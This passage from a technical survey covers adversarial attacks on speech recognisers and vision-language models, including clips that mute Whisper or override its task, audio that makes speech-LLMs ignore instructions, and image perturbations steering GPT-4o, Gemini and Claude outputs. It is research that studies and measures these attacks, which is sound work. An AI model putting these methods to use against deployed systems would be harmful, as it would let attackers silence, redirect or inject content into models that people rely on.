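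*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-second noise that garbles DeepSpeech's transcripts when added to recordings. The algorithm that makes the noise goes through 5,000 recordings in turn. Whenever the current noise leaves more than half of a transcript intact, the algorithm searches for a small addition that changes enough of the transcript, adds it to the noise and trims the result to a size limit. At an average relative loudness of −32 dB, the noise changed more than half of the transcript for 89% of unseen recordings. The attacker cannot choose what DeepSpeech writes instead, whereas Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which were about as loud, each produced a chosen sentence.

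### A clip that silences Whisper

Attackers can control the output more easily when they want the same very short one every time. Whisper stops transcribing when its decoder outputs an end-of-text token, so the transcript is empty if that token comes first. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) optimized a sound to make the decoder output that token first.

They put the sound before the speech instead of on top of it, which amounts to perturbing a recording that begins with a short silence. The attacker then doesn't have to match the timing of the words. If a is the clip and a ⊕ xⱼ is the clip followed by recording j, they maximise

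Πⱼ P(first token = end of text | a ⊕ xⱼ)

Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by J gives the average loss above. The clip lasts 0.64 seconds, or 10,240 samples, and no sample may exceed 0.02 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. The researchers used 2,864 audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech and trained a separate clip for each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium. Training took half an hour on an Nvidia A100 for the tiny multilingual model and more than eight hours for the medium one.

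The clips produced an empty transcript for 97.8% to 99.7% of 2,939 other LibriSpeech recordings, depending on the model. A random clip had no effect. Olivier and Raj had found that the first token of a target sentence was especially hard to change on Whisper, but this attack only has to change that token, and the attacker can learn how to do so from thousands of recordings.

The clips also worked on other kinds of speech, silencing 92% to 100% of recordings from lectures, BBC programmes and Common Voice. Changing the task weakened them more than changing the speaker or subject. When the researchers set Whisper to translate foreign speech into English, the tiny model's clip still silenced at least 94% of recordings in each of four languages, but the medium model's clip silenced only 11% of the French recordings and 51% of the German ones. The medium model's clip evidently depends in part on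 the decoder's task token.

Most failures were long recordings. On the medium model, normal transcripts averaged 43 words for the recordings that the clip failed to silence and 17 for the rest. Even in these failures, the clip reduced the average transcript to 25 words. A long recording gives the decoder more speech relative to the same 0.64 seconds of noise, and the gradients are consistent with this explanation. In successful attacks on the medium model, the first token was about 24 times as sensitive to the clip as to the speech, but in failures it was less than half as sensitive to the clip as to the speech.

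Raina and colleagues did not run a listening test, but they expect the clip to sound like static because its energy is similar across the frequency range. In a recording that peaks at 10,000 steps, the cap of 0.02 corresponds to a relative loudness of about −24 dB. The clip plays before the speaker begins, so no speech covers it and people would probably hear a short hiss, though a hiss at the start of a recording may not seem strange. *GhostPrefix* has since used such universal clips against wav2vec 2.0 as well as Whisper.

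Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, looked for less noticeable clips on two of the smaller English-only models. They found that a cap of 0.005 (12 dB lower) and a length of 0.4 seconds kept most of the effect. They then relaxed the objective, rewarding the end-of-text token at any of the first few positions, so that Whisper could write a little before it stopped. They conclude that this allows even quieter and shorter clips, but their results conflict. For the tiny model, the relaxed attack produced empty transcripts 0% of the time in one experiment and 98% in another. The search on the small model did not converge, and most of the figures come from a single run.

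### Changing the task or the language

Whisper's decoder receives a token that sets whether it transcribes or translates into English. An attacker who controls only the audio cannot change that token, but may be able to override it. Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, first ran the medium model in translation mode and saved its English output for each recording. They then trained a single clip to make the same model output that English text when set to transcribe. The target text therefore differs for each recording, and the targets have nothing in common except that they are translations.

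They tried three clips on French speech and used a language detector to estimate how likely each output was to be English.

| Amplitude cap | Length of clip | Average probability of English |
|---|---|---|
| No clip | – | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.64 s | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.64 s | 62% |
| 2.0 | 5.12 s | 98% |

For each recording, the output was either almost certainly English or almost certainly not, which the averages don't show. A stronger clip only increased the share of recordings that switched to English. This is probably because the model writes one token at a time, so a first word in English makes a second one more likely.

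The best result needed a conspicuous sound lasting five seconds. Its samples were capped at 2.0, which is no limit because an audio file cannot store a sample larger than 1. With the quiet clip, which resembles the one in the muting attack, the output stayed in French for more than half of the recordings.

With the strongest clip, the French translations were about as good as Whisper's normal ones, but the German, Russian and Korean translations were worse. For 167 of the Russian recordings, the output opened with "however, it is clear that", which happened only once without the clip. Whisper apparently interpreted the noise as those words. The clip's training had rewarded any sound that led to English text, including sounds that Whisper would interpret as an English phrase.

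*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) extends both objectives to language models that accept speech. One clip makes the model end its reply immediately, and another makes it ignore its instruction and carry out a different one. The target replies for training the second clip come either from people or from the model itself when it is given the attacker's instruction. The model's own replies can make training easier because they already match its style.

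Olivier and Raj attacked language detection in multilingual Whisper. When nobody specifies the language, the model detects it first and then transcribes accordingly. Detection is a simpler target than a sentence because the model only chooses from a fixed list. They trained one 30-second perturbation on 70 sentences, ten in each of seven languages, to make the medium model detect Serbian. At an SNR of about 40 dB, the perturbation raised the word error rate (WER) by 20 to 40 percentage points.

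Perturbations computed for each recording did more damage at 45 dB, raising the WER above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, which made up little of Whisper's training data. The output was mostly a meaningless mixture of the real language and the false one. A service that already knows the speaker's language can skip the detection step that the attack is meant to fool.

### Attacking words before anyone says them

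An ordinary perturbation can only be computed from the complete speech, while a universal one requires no information about it. Someone who wants to disturb a live conversation knows only what has been said so far, and by the time they have computed a perturbation for the most recent word, the speaker is already saying something else.

In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to produce perturbations for speech it has not yet received. It takes the last two seconds of sound and outputs half a second of noise to play half a second later. The network learns noise that disrupts recognition across the likely continuations, because predicting the speech would be too uncertain. One pass takes 0.014 seconds, which leaves time to record and play the sound.

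They limited the noise to 0.8% of the speech's peak, a relative loudness of −42 dB, and measured DeepSpeech's WER on LibriSpeech.

| Noise | WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random, same limit | 12.8% |
| Random, 12.5 times the limit | 47.1% |
| Gradient attack on past speech, applied to what follows | 20.5% |
| Predictive network | 80.2% |
| Gradient attack with the whole recording | 100.9% |

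The network's noise is only partly universal. When Chiquier and colleagues paired each speaker's speech with noise generated for another speaker, the WER fell from 80.2% to 35.0%. That is still far higher than the WER with random noise, but most of the damage depended on the speech the network had just received.

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues added a language model. A recogniser transcribes the opening seconds of speech, Llama 3 8B predicts up to 15 tokens of what comes next, and a second network turns the sound and the text into a three-second perturbation. After one second of speech, with no delay, this raised wav2vec 2.0's WER from 2% to 35.6% at an SNR of 20 dB. Their version of Chiquier and colleagues' network raised it to 12.2%. Chiquier and colleagues built the original for a different recogniser, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well it works.

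The 35.6% figure requires the perturbation to start as soon as the opening second ends, but the whole process takes about 0.6 seconds. The WER was 16.3% with a delay of 0.5 seconds and 18.9% with a delay of 1 second. The averages below, taken over openings of one to four seconds, show how much of the advantage remains with a delay.

| Delay | With the language model | Same network, sound only | Universal perturbation |
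|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 s | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 s | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

At realistic delays, the language model adds two or three percentage points, but it isn't clear that correct guesses are the reason. With no delay, replacing the guess with the recogniser's own transcript of the coming words made the attack weaker, at 17.9% on average. If the advantage came from knowing the next words, that version should have been stronger. The universal perturbation ignores the speaker and has no delay, yet it performs surprisingly close to both networks.

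### Keeping conversations from being transcribed

Chiquier and colleagues designed their noise for people who do not want nearby devices to transcribe them. A muting clip could similarly protect a recording that someone sends over a network, but Raina and colleagues point out that the same technique could also hide hate speech from automatic moderation.

To people in the room, the camouflage noise sounds like a quiet air conditioner. Volunteers who transcribed the altered speech made 4% more errors. The noise would also disrupt live captions for anyone present who depends on them.

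It also doesn't hide every word. Common words such as "the" and "they" were the hardest to disrupt, and these reveal little, but some words with more content, such as "held" and "often", also came through. Longer words were generally easier to hide, and "remembered" became almost unrecognisable. The network was trained on English audiobooks, and its makers warn that it may work less well for other languages and for people with speech impediments.

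The larger difficulty is that the speaker has to guess which recogniser an eavesdropper will use. The noise was not trained against wav2vec 2.0 and raised that model's WER to only 28%, and Xie and colleagues' perturbations had almost no effect on Whisper. An eavesdropper can also keep the recording and try another recogniser later, or remove a fixed sound by cutting off a muting clip they recognise or subtracting a universal perturbation they know. A changing noise is harder to subtract, but Chiquier and colleagues themselves caution against relying on it.

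### Seven patches for any picture

*CaptionFool* (March 2026) pursues the same goal for images but limits the perturbation differently. It attacks BLIP, a captioning model from Salesforce whose encoder divides a picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The paper counts 577 patches, but a picture of 384 × 384 pixels has 576, and the remaining one is a summary token that contains no pixels. The attack changes only seven squares, about 1.2% of the picture.

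The attacker starts with 20 photographs and finds the squares that receive the most attention in BLIP's encoder across the set. The attack then adds the same pattern to those squares in every photograph. Over 150 steps, it adjusts the pattern to make BLIP write "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word, while a second term in the loss draws the encoder's attention to the altered squares. The choice of squares matters because attention lets a few squares affect how the encoder represents all the others.

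The test used 50 photographs from MSCOCO. For 11 harmless words, including "balloon", "pillow" and "colonel", the average success rate was 94% with seven squares, 84% with five and about 50% with three. With three squares, the rates for individual words ranged from 10% for "wires" to 80% for "bottle". With seven squares, the success rates for two groups of offensive words, one of them chosen to evade keyword filters, were 96% and 95%.

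"Success" seems to mean that the word appears somewhere in the caption. One published example for "bottle" is "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". This caption departs from the template and keeps part of what may be the real scene. The attack is closer to Chen and colleagues' keyword version than to their exact captions, and the experiment doesn't test longer sentences. With fifty photographs, the success rates are also somewhat uncertain. If a word succeeds on 47 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 83% to 99%.

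The change can be easy to see despite its small area. The attack can give pixels inside the seven squares any valid value, so the squares can look like blocks of coloured noise, and the perturbation is very large by the L∞ norm. A second version scatters the changes over the picture, which looks more natural, but it has to alter about a third of the pixels to reach success rates of 84% to 100%. *CaptionFool* shows that one pattern can control many captions, but it doesn't show that a viewer would overlook the pattern.

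### One image for many questions

A user can ask a vision-language model anything about a picture, so an attacker may want the perturbation to be universal over questions instead of images. The average in the objective then runs over questions q₁ to q_J, while the picture stays the same:

minimise (1/J) Σⱼ L(x + δ, qⱼ, y*)

Attention Hijacking, described earlier, also averages over extra questions during its search, but this contributed little to its success on unrelated questions in a test on InternVL-2.5. Wang and colleagues tested each component separately, with a polite refusal as the target. The full attack produced the refusal word for word for 99.6% of unrelated questions. The rate was 96.0% without the extra questions, but it fell to 14.0% when the search kept them and dropped the term that favours attention to the image.

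They also made a model answer "No, there is nothing in the image" to questions about objects in photographs. At a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95.6% of held-out questions, compared with 39.6% for projected gradient descent. The unaltered photographs already scored 22% on this test, so the attack raised the score by about 74 percentage points.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tried to make such images look ordinary. They began with a method by Rahmatullaev and colleagues that optimises one image over 60 questions and several models at once, drawing a question at random at each step. The result does not resemble a photograph, so they passed it through AnyAttack's network, which turns the image's features into a perturbation of at most 16/255, and added this perturbation to seven ordinary pictures. The seven target outputs included a web address and a request for payment details.

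In 66.4% of 6,615 pairs of answers, the answer with the perturbation differed noticeably from the one without it. Only 50 answers, or 0.8%, contained anything related to the target, and two contained the target itself. The successes were mostly on screenshots and documents, where a web address or an account number would be plausible. Nearly all the unchanged answers came from one model, BLIP-2, which the perturbation did not affect in any of its 2,205 pairs.

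A language model judged whether the target had appeared, and the researchers compared its decisions only with those of another language model. Even if many of those decisions were wrong, the attack would still have disturbed answers far more often than it produced the chosen one. The likely cause is the transfer onto photographs. AnyAttack's network receives a summary of what the first image depicts, which is unlikely to preserve an exact phrase. Wang and colleagues optimised the final photograph directly, through the model they meant to attack, and kept control of every character in the output.

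## Attacking models whose weights are hidden

Without a model's weights, an attacker can either query the target many times or compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it transfers to the target.

### Querying the target

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to change one input value at a time by a small amount h and see how the loss responds:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h eᵢ, y*) − L(x, y*)] / h

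Here eᵢ changes only value i. For a five-second clip of 80,000 samples, one such gradient takes 80,001 queries, and targeted attacks on speech often need thousands of gradients. Query attacks therefore use searches that are less accurate but need fewer queries.

Alzantot and colleagues' random search, described earlier, succeeded in 87% of attempts on single-word commands. Such commands suit a query attack because each query returns a probability for the attacker's word. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Taori and colleagues extended the search to two-word phrases on DeepSpeech. They ranked the altered recordings by CTC loss and switched to estimating gradients at randomly chosen samples once the transcript was within a few letters of the target. After 3,000 rounds, 35% of attempts produced the exact phrase, whereas Carlini and Wagner, who had access to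 the model's gradients, always succeeded with longer phrases.

Both query attacks need the model's probabilities, but a commercial service may return only text. Most queries would then return an unchanged transcript and give the attacker no information. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) chose transfer attacks in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* because query attacks are costly and often inefficient in practice.

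### Why a chosen output transfers less easily than an error

Suppose "sign" leads "bear" by 4 logits on both the surrogate and the hidden model. A perturbation shifts the difference by 5 on the surrogate, so "bear" wins there by 1. If only 70% of the effect carries over, the shift on the hidden model is 3.5 and "sign" still wins. An attacker can compensate by requiring a larger margin on the surrogate. With a margin of κ = 10, the attack continues until the shift on the surrogate is 14. The shift on the hidden model is then 9.8, and "bear" wins by 5.8.

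A targeted attack on a hidden model is harder when the target is a sentence, because every word must be correct. If each of ten target words has an 80% chance of appearing in the correct position, and the chances are independent, all ten appear correctly 11% of the time. Under the same assumption, an untargeted attack with a 20% chance of spoiling each word causes at least one error 89% of the time. Real decoders do not treat words independently, but targeted attacks are still harder than untargeted ones.

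Many different changes to a picture's features will make its description wrong, but a targeted perturbation has to produce the same new meaning in every encoder. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason targeted attacks are particularly hard to transfer between models.

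### From Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell

Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on Show-and-Tell and gave the successful images to Show-Attend-and-Tell. They counted a perturbation as transferable if the second model's caption was similar, though not necessarily identical, to the target caption. They measured similarity with several scores, including BLEU-4, which rewards shared sequences of up to four words and runs from 0 to 1.

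Two captioning models often describe the same unaltered photograph differently, and the captions from these two had a BLEU-4 score of 0.352 when compared with each other. So even a perturbation that transferred perfectly would probably score no more than about 0.35 against the target. The table shows how close the attack came to that limit as the researchers raised the margin κ and the constant c.

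| κ | c | Average L2 norm | BLEU-4 against the target | BLEU-4 against the original image's caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.5 | 0.198 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

Doubling the perturbation's norm from 11 to 22 brought almost no further improvement, perhaps because the perturbation had already moved the shared features as far as was useful. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary disagreement between the models accounts for most of the remaining gap. This conclusion is a little generous, since 0.245 is only 70% of 0.352, though the ratio is 77% under METEOR. In one published example, the target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard" and Show-Attend-and-Tell wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air".

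The test was also easy because both models used the Inception-v3 image network and the same training photographs, and their encoders differed only through fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues say that their images also fooled NeuralTalk2, another captioning model, but the evidence is unclear. They report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions". If "original" refers to captions of the unaltered images, such a high score would mean that the captions changed little.

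### Matching features instead of words

An attacker who does not know the decoder can leave the words out of the loss altogether. They choose a picture that shows what they want the model to describe, and change the original until an encoder gives both pictures similar features:

minimise D(f(x + δ), f(x_target)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the encoder and D is a distance, such as the squared difference between the two lists of features or one minus their cosine similarity. A decoder given the target picture's features should describe the target picture, whatever the decoder's weights are.

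Aafaq, Akhtar and colleagues applied this idea to captioning in *Controlled Caption Generation for Images Through Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They trained a generator network to turn a fixed random pattern into a perturbation, added it to photographs of one class, and compared the resulting features with those of a target photograph. They call the method a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN normally trains two networks against each other, but their second network is an ordinary pretrained image network, with its classification layer removed, that supplies the features.

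The attacker knew the encoder but not the language model. An attempt succeeded if the altered picture and the target picture received identical captions or, under a looser criterion, captions with a METEOR score above 0.15. The limits in brightness steps are calculated.

| Captioning model | Largest change | Identical caption | METEOR above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Tell | about 6 steps | 31.9% | 71.3% |
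| Show-and-Tell | about 38 steps | 64.1% | 90.1% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | about 6 steps | 39.3% | 74.6% |
| Show-Attend-and-Tell | about 38 steps | 66.7% | 95.3% |

With the larger limit, Show-and-Tell's rate of identical captions was nearly twice the 34.5% that Chen and colleagues reached by attacking the classifier. Their figure counted any related word as a success. The METEOR threshold is the same lenient one used in the attack on DenseCap. For example, the caption "a dog looks around while sitting in a room" scored above 0.20 against the target "A black and white dog sits next to a bottle on the ground".

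Zhao and colleagues extended feature matching to large vision-language models in 2023 with an attack called AttackVLM. Their surrogates included CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. An attacker can therefore target a sentence by bringing the altered picture's vector close to the sentence's vector. AttackVLM works better when an image generator first draws the sentence and the attacker matches the altered picture to that drawing instead.

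Cao and colleagues compared both versions with their own attack on five open models. They took 1,000 photographs, assigned each a random target caption, and limited changes to 8 brightness steps. Their attack uses the Q-Former, a component of some vision-language models that condenses an image into 32 vectors for the language model. They adjusted each picture to bring the closest of the 32 vectors nearer the target sentence, and to make the Q-Former's text decoder write that sentence and its matching test accept the picture and sentence as a pair. GPT-4 judged whether each answer fully matched the target.

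| Hidden model | Matching the sentence | Matching a drawing of it | Cao and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 60.8% | 69.3% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 59.9% | 66.3% | 75.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 59.9% | 72.6% | 87.2% |
| LLaVA | 37.6% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 28.7% | 34.2% | 40.4% |

Cao and colleagues call this a black-box setting, but in every case the surrogate had the same vision encoder as the model under attack, so the perturbation had to transfer only to the parts after the encoder. The two LLaVA models have no Q-Former, which may be one reason for their lower rates.

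The setting is still realistic for some systems, because developers often reuse encoders. Zini and colleagues point out that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL has the same vision encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version they attacked. An attacker could compute a perturbation on a public encoder and use it against any product that uses that encoder.

Feature matching can also change a single detail. In 1,065 tests, Cao and colleagues tried to change the answer to one question about a picture, such as what colour a coat is, while keeping the answer to an unrelated question correct. They added a penalty that keeps the 29 vectors least related to the target close to their original values. BLIP-2 gave the false answer in 83.3% of cases and answered the unrelated question correctly in 85.2%. This test is stricter than judging whether two captions have the same meaning, because the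 output must match a short target answer.

### Commercial vision-language models

The developers of commercial models do not publish their encoders, so the attacker has to use an encoder trained elsewhere and hope that it represents pictures in a similar way. Li and colleagues tested AttackVLM's image matching on GPT-4o, and it succeeded only 2% of the time, even with a budget of 16 steps. When such older attacks failed, the commercial model sometimes gave a vague description, such as calling the picture "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 did so in 45% to 76% of failures, depending on the attack. The perturbation evidently disrupted the model's processing of the picture without adding a recognisable object.

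M-Attack, their own method, makes two changes. At every step it crops a random part of the altered picture, covering between half and all of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then compares this crop with the target picture, or with a crop of it, using three CLIP encoders at once:

maximise (1/3) Σⱼ cos(fⱼ(crop(x + δ)), fⱼ(crop(x_target)))

Because the crops overlap, each region has to resemble the target both alone and as part of many larger regions. This discourages patterns that work only when an encoder receives the entire picture. When Li and colleagues compared whole pictures instead, the altered image came closest to the target in the surrogates' features but transferred worst. A low loss on the surrogate may therefore mean that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of that model. Using one encoder instead of three lowered success by about 40%.

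The test used 100 pictures and 300 steps per picture. The researchers had the commercial model describe both the altered picture and the target picture, then compared the descriptions using an automatic score, GPTScore. They counted a similarity above 0.3 as a success.

| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8 steps | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16 steps | 95% | 78% | 29% |

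Li and colleagues also wrote several keywords for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake", and had GPT-4o check which keywords each description conveyed. They reviewed a fifth of its decisions by hand. The next table gives the results at 16 steps.

| Keywords conveyed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 82% | 75% | 31% |
| More than half | 54% | 53% | 18% |
| All | 13% | 11% | 3% |

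On GPT-4o, at least 13 of the 95 attempts that counted as successes by the similarity score conveyed none of the keywords, and only 13% of all attempts conveyed every keyword. Even a description that conveys every keyword can use any wording, so producing an exact sentence is harder still. An attacker can make GPT-4o describe roughly the scene they want, but has little control over what it writes. Liu and Lao's experiment also suggests that this control is limited, since the target text itself appeared in only two of 6,615 answers.

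M-Attack worked equally well on two other OpenAI models of that period, GPT-4.5 (95%) and the reasoning model o1 (94%). Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning happens only in text, after the vision component has misread the picture. The rates for Claude 3.7 were 37% without extended reasoning and 35% with it. The rates differ much more between companies than between models with and without reasoning, which suggests that the encoder or the image processing matters most, although neither company has published these.

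Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In October 2026, Jia and colleagues wrote that existing targeted attacks still had limited success against advanced closed models. They name GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among current commercial models. They attribute the limited success partly to summarising a whole picture in a single vector, which discards detail. Their attack matches the altered picture to the target using both that vector and the features of individual patches. It groups similar patches into clusters, then matches the two pictures' clusters using optimal transport, a method for finding the closest overall match between two sets.

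Strict optimal transport must pair every cluster, even those with no good counterpart. It might match a patch of sky to part of a dog, and the resulting gradient would reflect an accidental similarity in one encoder. Jia and colleagues therefore relax the requirement for clusters with weak matches. During the search they also vary the picture's brightness and colour balance, so the perturbation depends less on how one encoder responds to light and colour. They report that the attack beats earlier methods on both open and closed models.

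### Chosen phrases rarely transfer between recognisers

Targeted perturbations have mostly failed to transfer between speech recognisers. Xie and colleagues cite *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022) for the finding that targeted perturbations computed by optimisation are unlikely to transfer between real recognisers. The 2022 paper links the failure to several factors, including the recogniser's preprocessing, recurrent layers, vocabulary size and output length.

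The contrast with images is partly due to how success is defined. M-Attack succeeds if GPT-4o describes a scene similar to the target, whereas a speech attack usually has to produce particular words. Most of the successes on commercial vision-language models would also count as failures by that stricter standard. Speech is also harder to attack because the features of a sentence have to arrive in the right order and at suitable times.

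Olivier, Abdullah and Raj reported an exception in *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022), where targeted attacks transferred between closely related speech recognisers. The recognisers, which included wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, had first learned from unlabelled speech. Perturbations at an SNR of about 30 dB transferred the attacker's text between them with up to 80% accuracy. Ablation experiments identified self-supervised pretraining as the main cause. These models learn to predict hidden parts of the audio from the rest, so they may rely on similar features even when their designs differ.

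### The null result on Whisper

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues tested how well their untargeted attack on live speech transferred to other models. They trained the generator against either wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, then tested its output on models not used in its training. The table gives the word error rates when the generator had received one second of speech and acted without delay. On unaltered speech, the rates were about 2% for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and about 4% for Whisper small.

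| Surrogate | On the surrogate itself | On the other of the two | On Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 35.6% | 19.1% | 4.9% |
| HuBERT | 21.2% | 12.0% | 4.8% |

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT have similar pretraining, and both read the raw waveform and use CTC. Perturbations transferred between them in all 12 combinations of timing. On Whisper, the researchers tried two further attacks, a universal perturbation and a generator that received a transcript of the coming words. Each of the four attacks produced an average word error rate between 4.4% and 4.6%, and the highest single rate was 5.3%. Even within the three seconds that carried the noise, the median word error rate was 0%.

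Xie and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's architecture. Its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged one, and its encoder processes 30 seconds of audio at once, including clean speech on both sides of the noise. Whisper also takes a spectrogram as input, so noise designed for networks that take the raw waveform may have little effect on it.

The experiment does not fully support this explanation. All four attacks used a wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT surrogate, and none could adjust its noise to the sound of the words it covered. Olivier and Raj showed that Whisper is vulnerable to much quieter perturbations when the attacker has its weights. The experiment shows that these particular surrogates did not help against Whisper, and Xie and colleagues suggest that adding a surrogate more like Whisper might change the result.

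### An ensemble attack that reached commercial recognisers

Zhang and colleagues published such an attack in November 2026. It ignores the transcript and tries to change what several speech encoders extract from the recording:

minimise Σₖ cos(fₖ(x), fₖ(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum covers HuBERT, Whisper's encoder, S3Tokenizer and a fixed calculation of the sound's frequency content. The loss also includes the masking penalty described earlier and a term for the perturbation's L2 norm. Each recording takes 500 steps, or about 22 seconds of computing per second of audio, so the attack works on files but is too slow for live speech.

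The perturbation budget is 8/255 of full scale. In a recording that peaks at 10,000 steps, this allows a relative loudness of about −20 dB. The average SNR was 16.3 dB for the English recordings, which came from one speaker, and 17.7 dB for the Chinese ones. The random noise was slightly louder, with an SNR of 15.2 dB. The table shows word error rates on systems that were not among the surrogates.

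| Recogniser | English, unaltered | English, random noise | English, attack | Chinese, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% | 18.8% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% | 144.6% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% | 29.0% |
| iFlytek (commercial) | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% | 19.2% |
| Doubao (commercial) | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 6.3% |
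| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (commercial) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% | 60.1% |

The attack caused far more errors than the louder random noise on GPT-4o-mini-transcribe, OpenAI's commercial recogniser. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model whose encoder is not public, reached an error rate of 81% on Chinese speech. ByteDance's Doubao was the most resistant, with a fairly low error rate on Chinese speech. Whisper's word error rate rose to 111%, but this is not evidence of transfer because its encoder was one of the surrogates. The same caution applies to Qwen2-Audio's 97% on the English recordings, because that model uses an encoder from Whisper.

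Listeners can hear the perturbation. Twenty people rated the audio quality of the altered English recordings at 3.01 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the match between the spoken words and the text at 4.32. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or street.

### Surrogates, loudness or goal

The ensemble attack differs from the failures that Abdullah and colleagues describe in the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues push the features away from the original in any direction and accept any transcript the recogniser produces. To choose the words, they would have to pull the features of several encoders towards those of a particular sentence and hope that an unknown decoder would output it. But the attacker's goal cannot explain why the ensemble attack transferred to new models when Xie and colleagues' attack did not affect Whisper, because both attacks were untargeted.

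Loudness probably contributed. Xie and colleagues' noise was 3.7 dB quieter relative to the speech it covered, so its relative norm was about two-thirds as large. It also covered only three seconds, but the short duration cannot explain why the median number of errors within those three seconds was zero. When Zhang and colleagues halved the amplitude of their perturbation, a cut of 6 dB, HuBERT's word error rate was still 59%. HuBERT was a surrogate, though, so the same cut might weaken the attack more on a hidden model.

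Another result in Zhang and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against loudness as the main cause. E2E-VGuard, a method for protecting voices from cloning, added more noise than their attack (an SNR of 14.3 dB) but raised GPT-4o-mini-transcribe's word error rate only to 8.0%. E2E-VGuard was designed for a different purpose, so this result doesn't cleanly test the surrogates either.

The choice of surrogates most likely explains the transfer. The ensemble included Whisper's encoder, which was trained on a large collection of transcribed speech and takes spectrograms as input, as many current recognisers do. Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to encoders having similar spectrogram inputs and similar representations of speech. The input cannot be the whole reason, since HuBERT takes the waveform, but their experiment on combined gradients, described earlier, also found a direction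 to which several encoders were sensitive. How much the commercial systems have in common with the surrogates is unknown, though GPT-4o-mini-transcribe and Whisper both come from OpenAI and could share training data or design.

The two attacks also differ in how they compute the noise. Zhang and colleagues had the complete recording and refined the noise 500 times, whereas Xie and colleagues' generator produced it in one pass before the words were spoken. An experiment could separate these explanations by running the 500-step search with only wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT as surrogates, at an SNR of 20 dB, and testing the result on Whisper. If Whisper still transcribed the speech correctly, the surrogates would be the likely cause of the null result. If it did not, the null result would be due more to the difficulty of attacking words in advance.

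## When the altered file is compressed, played aloud or photographed

Most attacks described so far assume that the model receives exactly the numbers the attacker computed. But a website may shrink a picture and save it as a JPEG, and a recording may reach the recogniser through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone. Carlini and Wagner found that adding random noise to an altered recording could remove the attacker's chosen phrase from the transcript, even when the noise was too faint to affect the transcript of an ordinary recording.

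### Why the smallest perturbations break first

A search for the smallest perturbation produces an input for which the attacker's chosen text scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. The input therefore lies just past a decision boundary, where the model's output changes from one text to another, and a small disturbance such as compression can move it back across. The correct transcript of clear speech usually scores much higher than the alternatives, so the same disturbance leaves it unchanged.

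In an invented example, a target text has 30 characters, and each scores 0.1 higher than its closest competitor. If noise shifts each lead by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, a single character keeps its lead 84% of the time, but all 30 do so only 0.6% of the time. With leads of 0.3, all 30 characters keep their leads 96% of the time.

An altered file that fools a model with high confidence can still fail once it is distorted. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered pictures, photographed the printouts and ran the photographs through an image classifier. One of their attacks changed each pixel value by up to 16 steps and aimed for the label the classifier scored as least likely. Photographing the printouts restored the correct label for 72% of the errors on randomly chosen pictures,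 and for 88% on pictures selected because the classifier had at least 80% confidence in its wrong answer. They suggest that iterative attacks often reach high confidence through subtle patterns that do not survive photography.

### Averaging over distortions

An attacker can instead look for a perturbation that keeps its lead under many distortions. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call this method expectation over transformation. If t is a distortion drawn at random from a collection T, such as a set of small rotations or room echoes, the attacker solves

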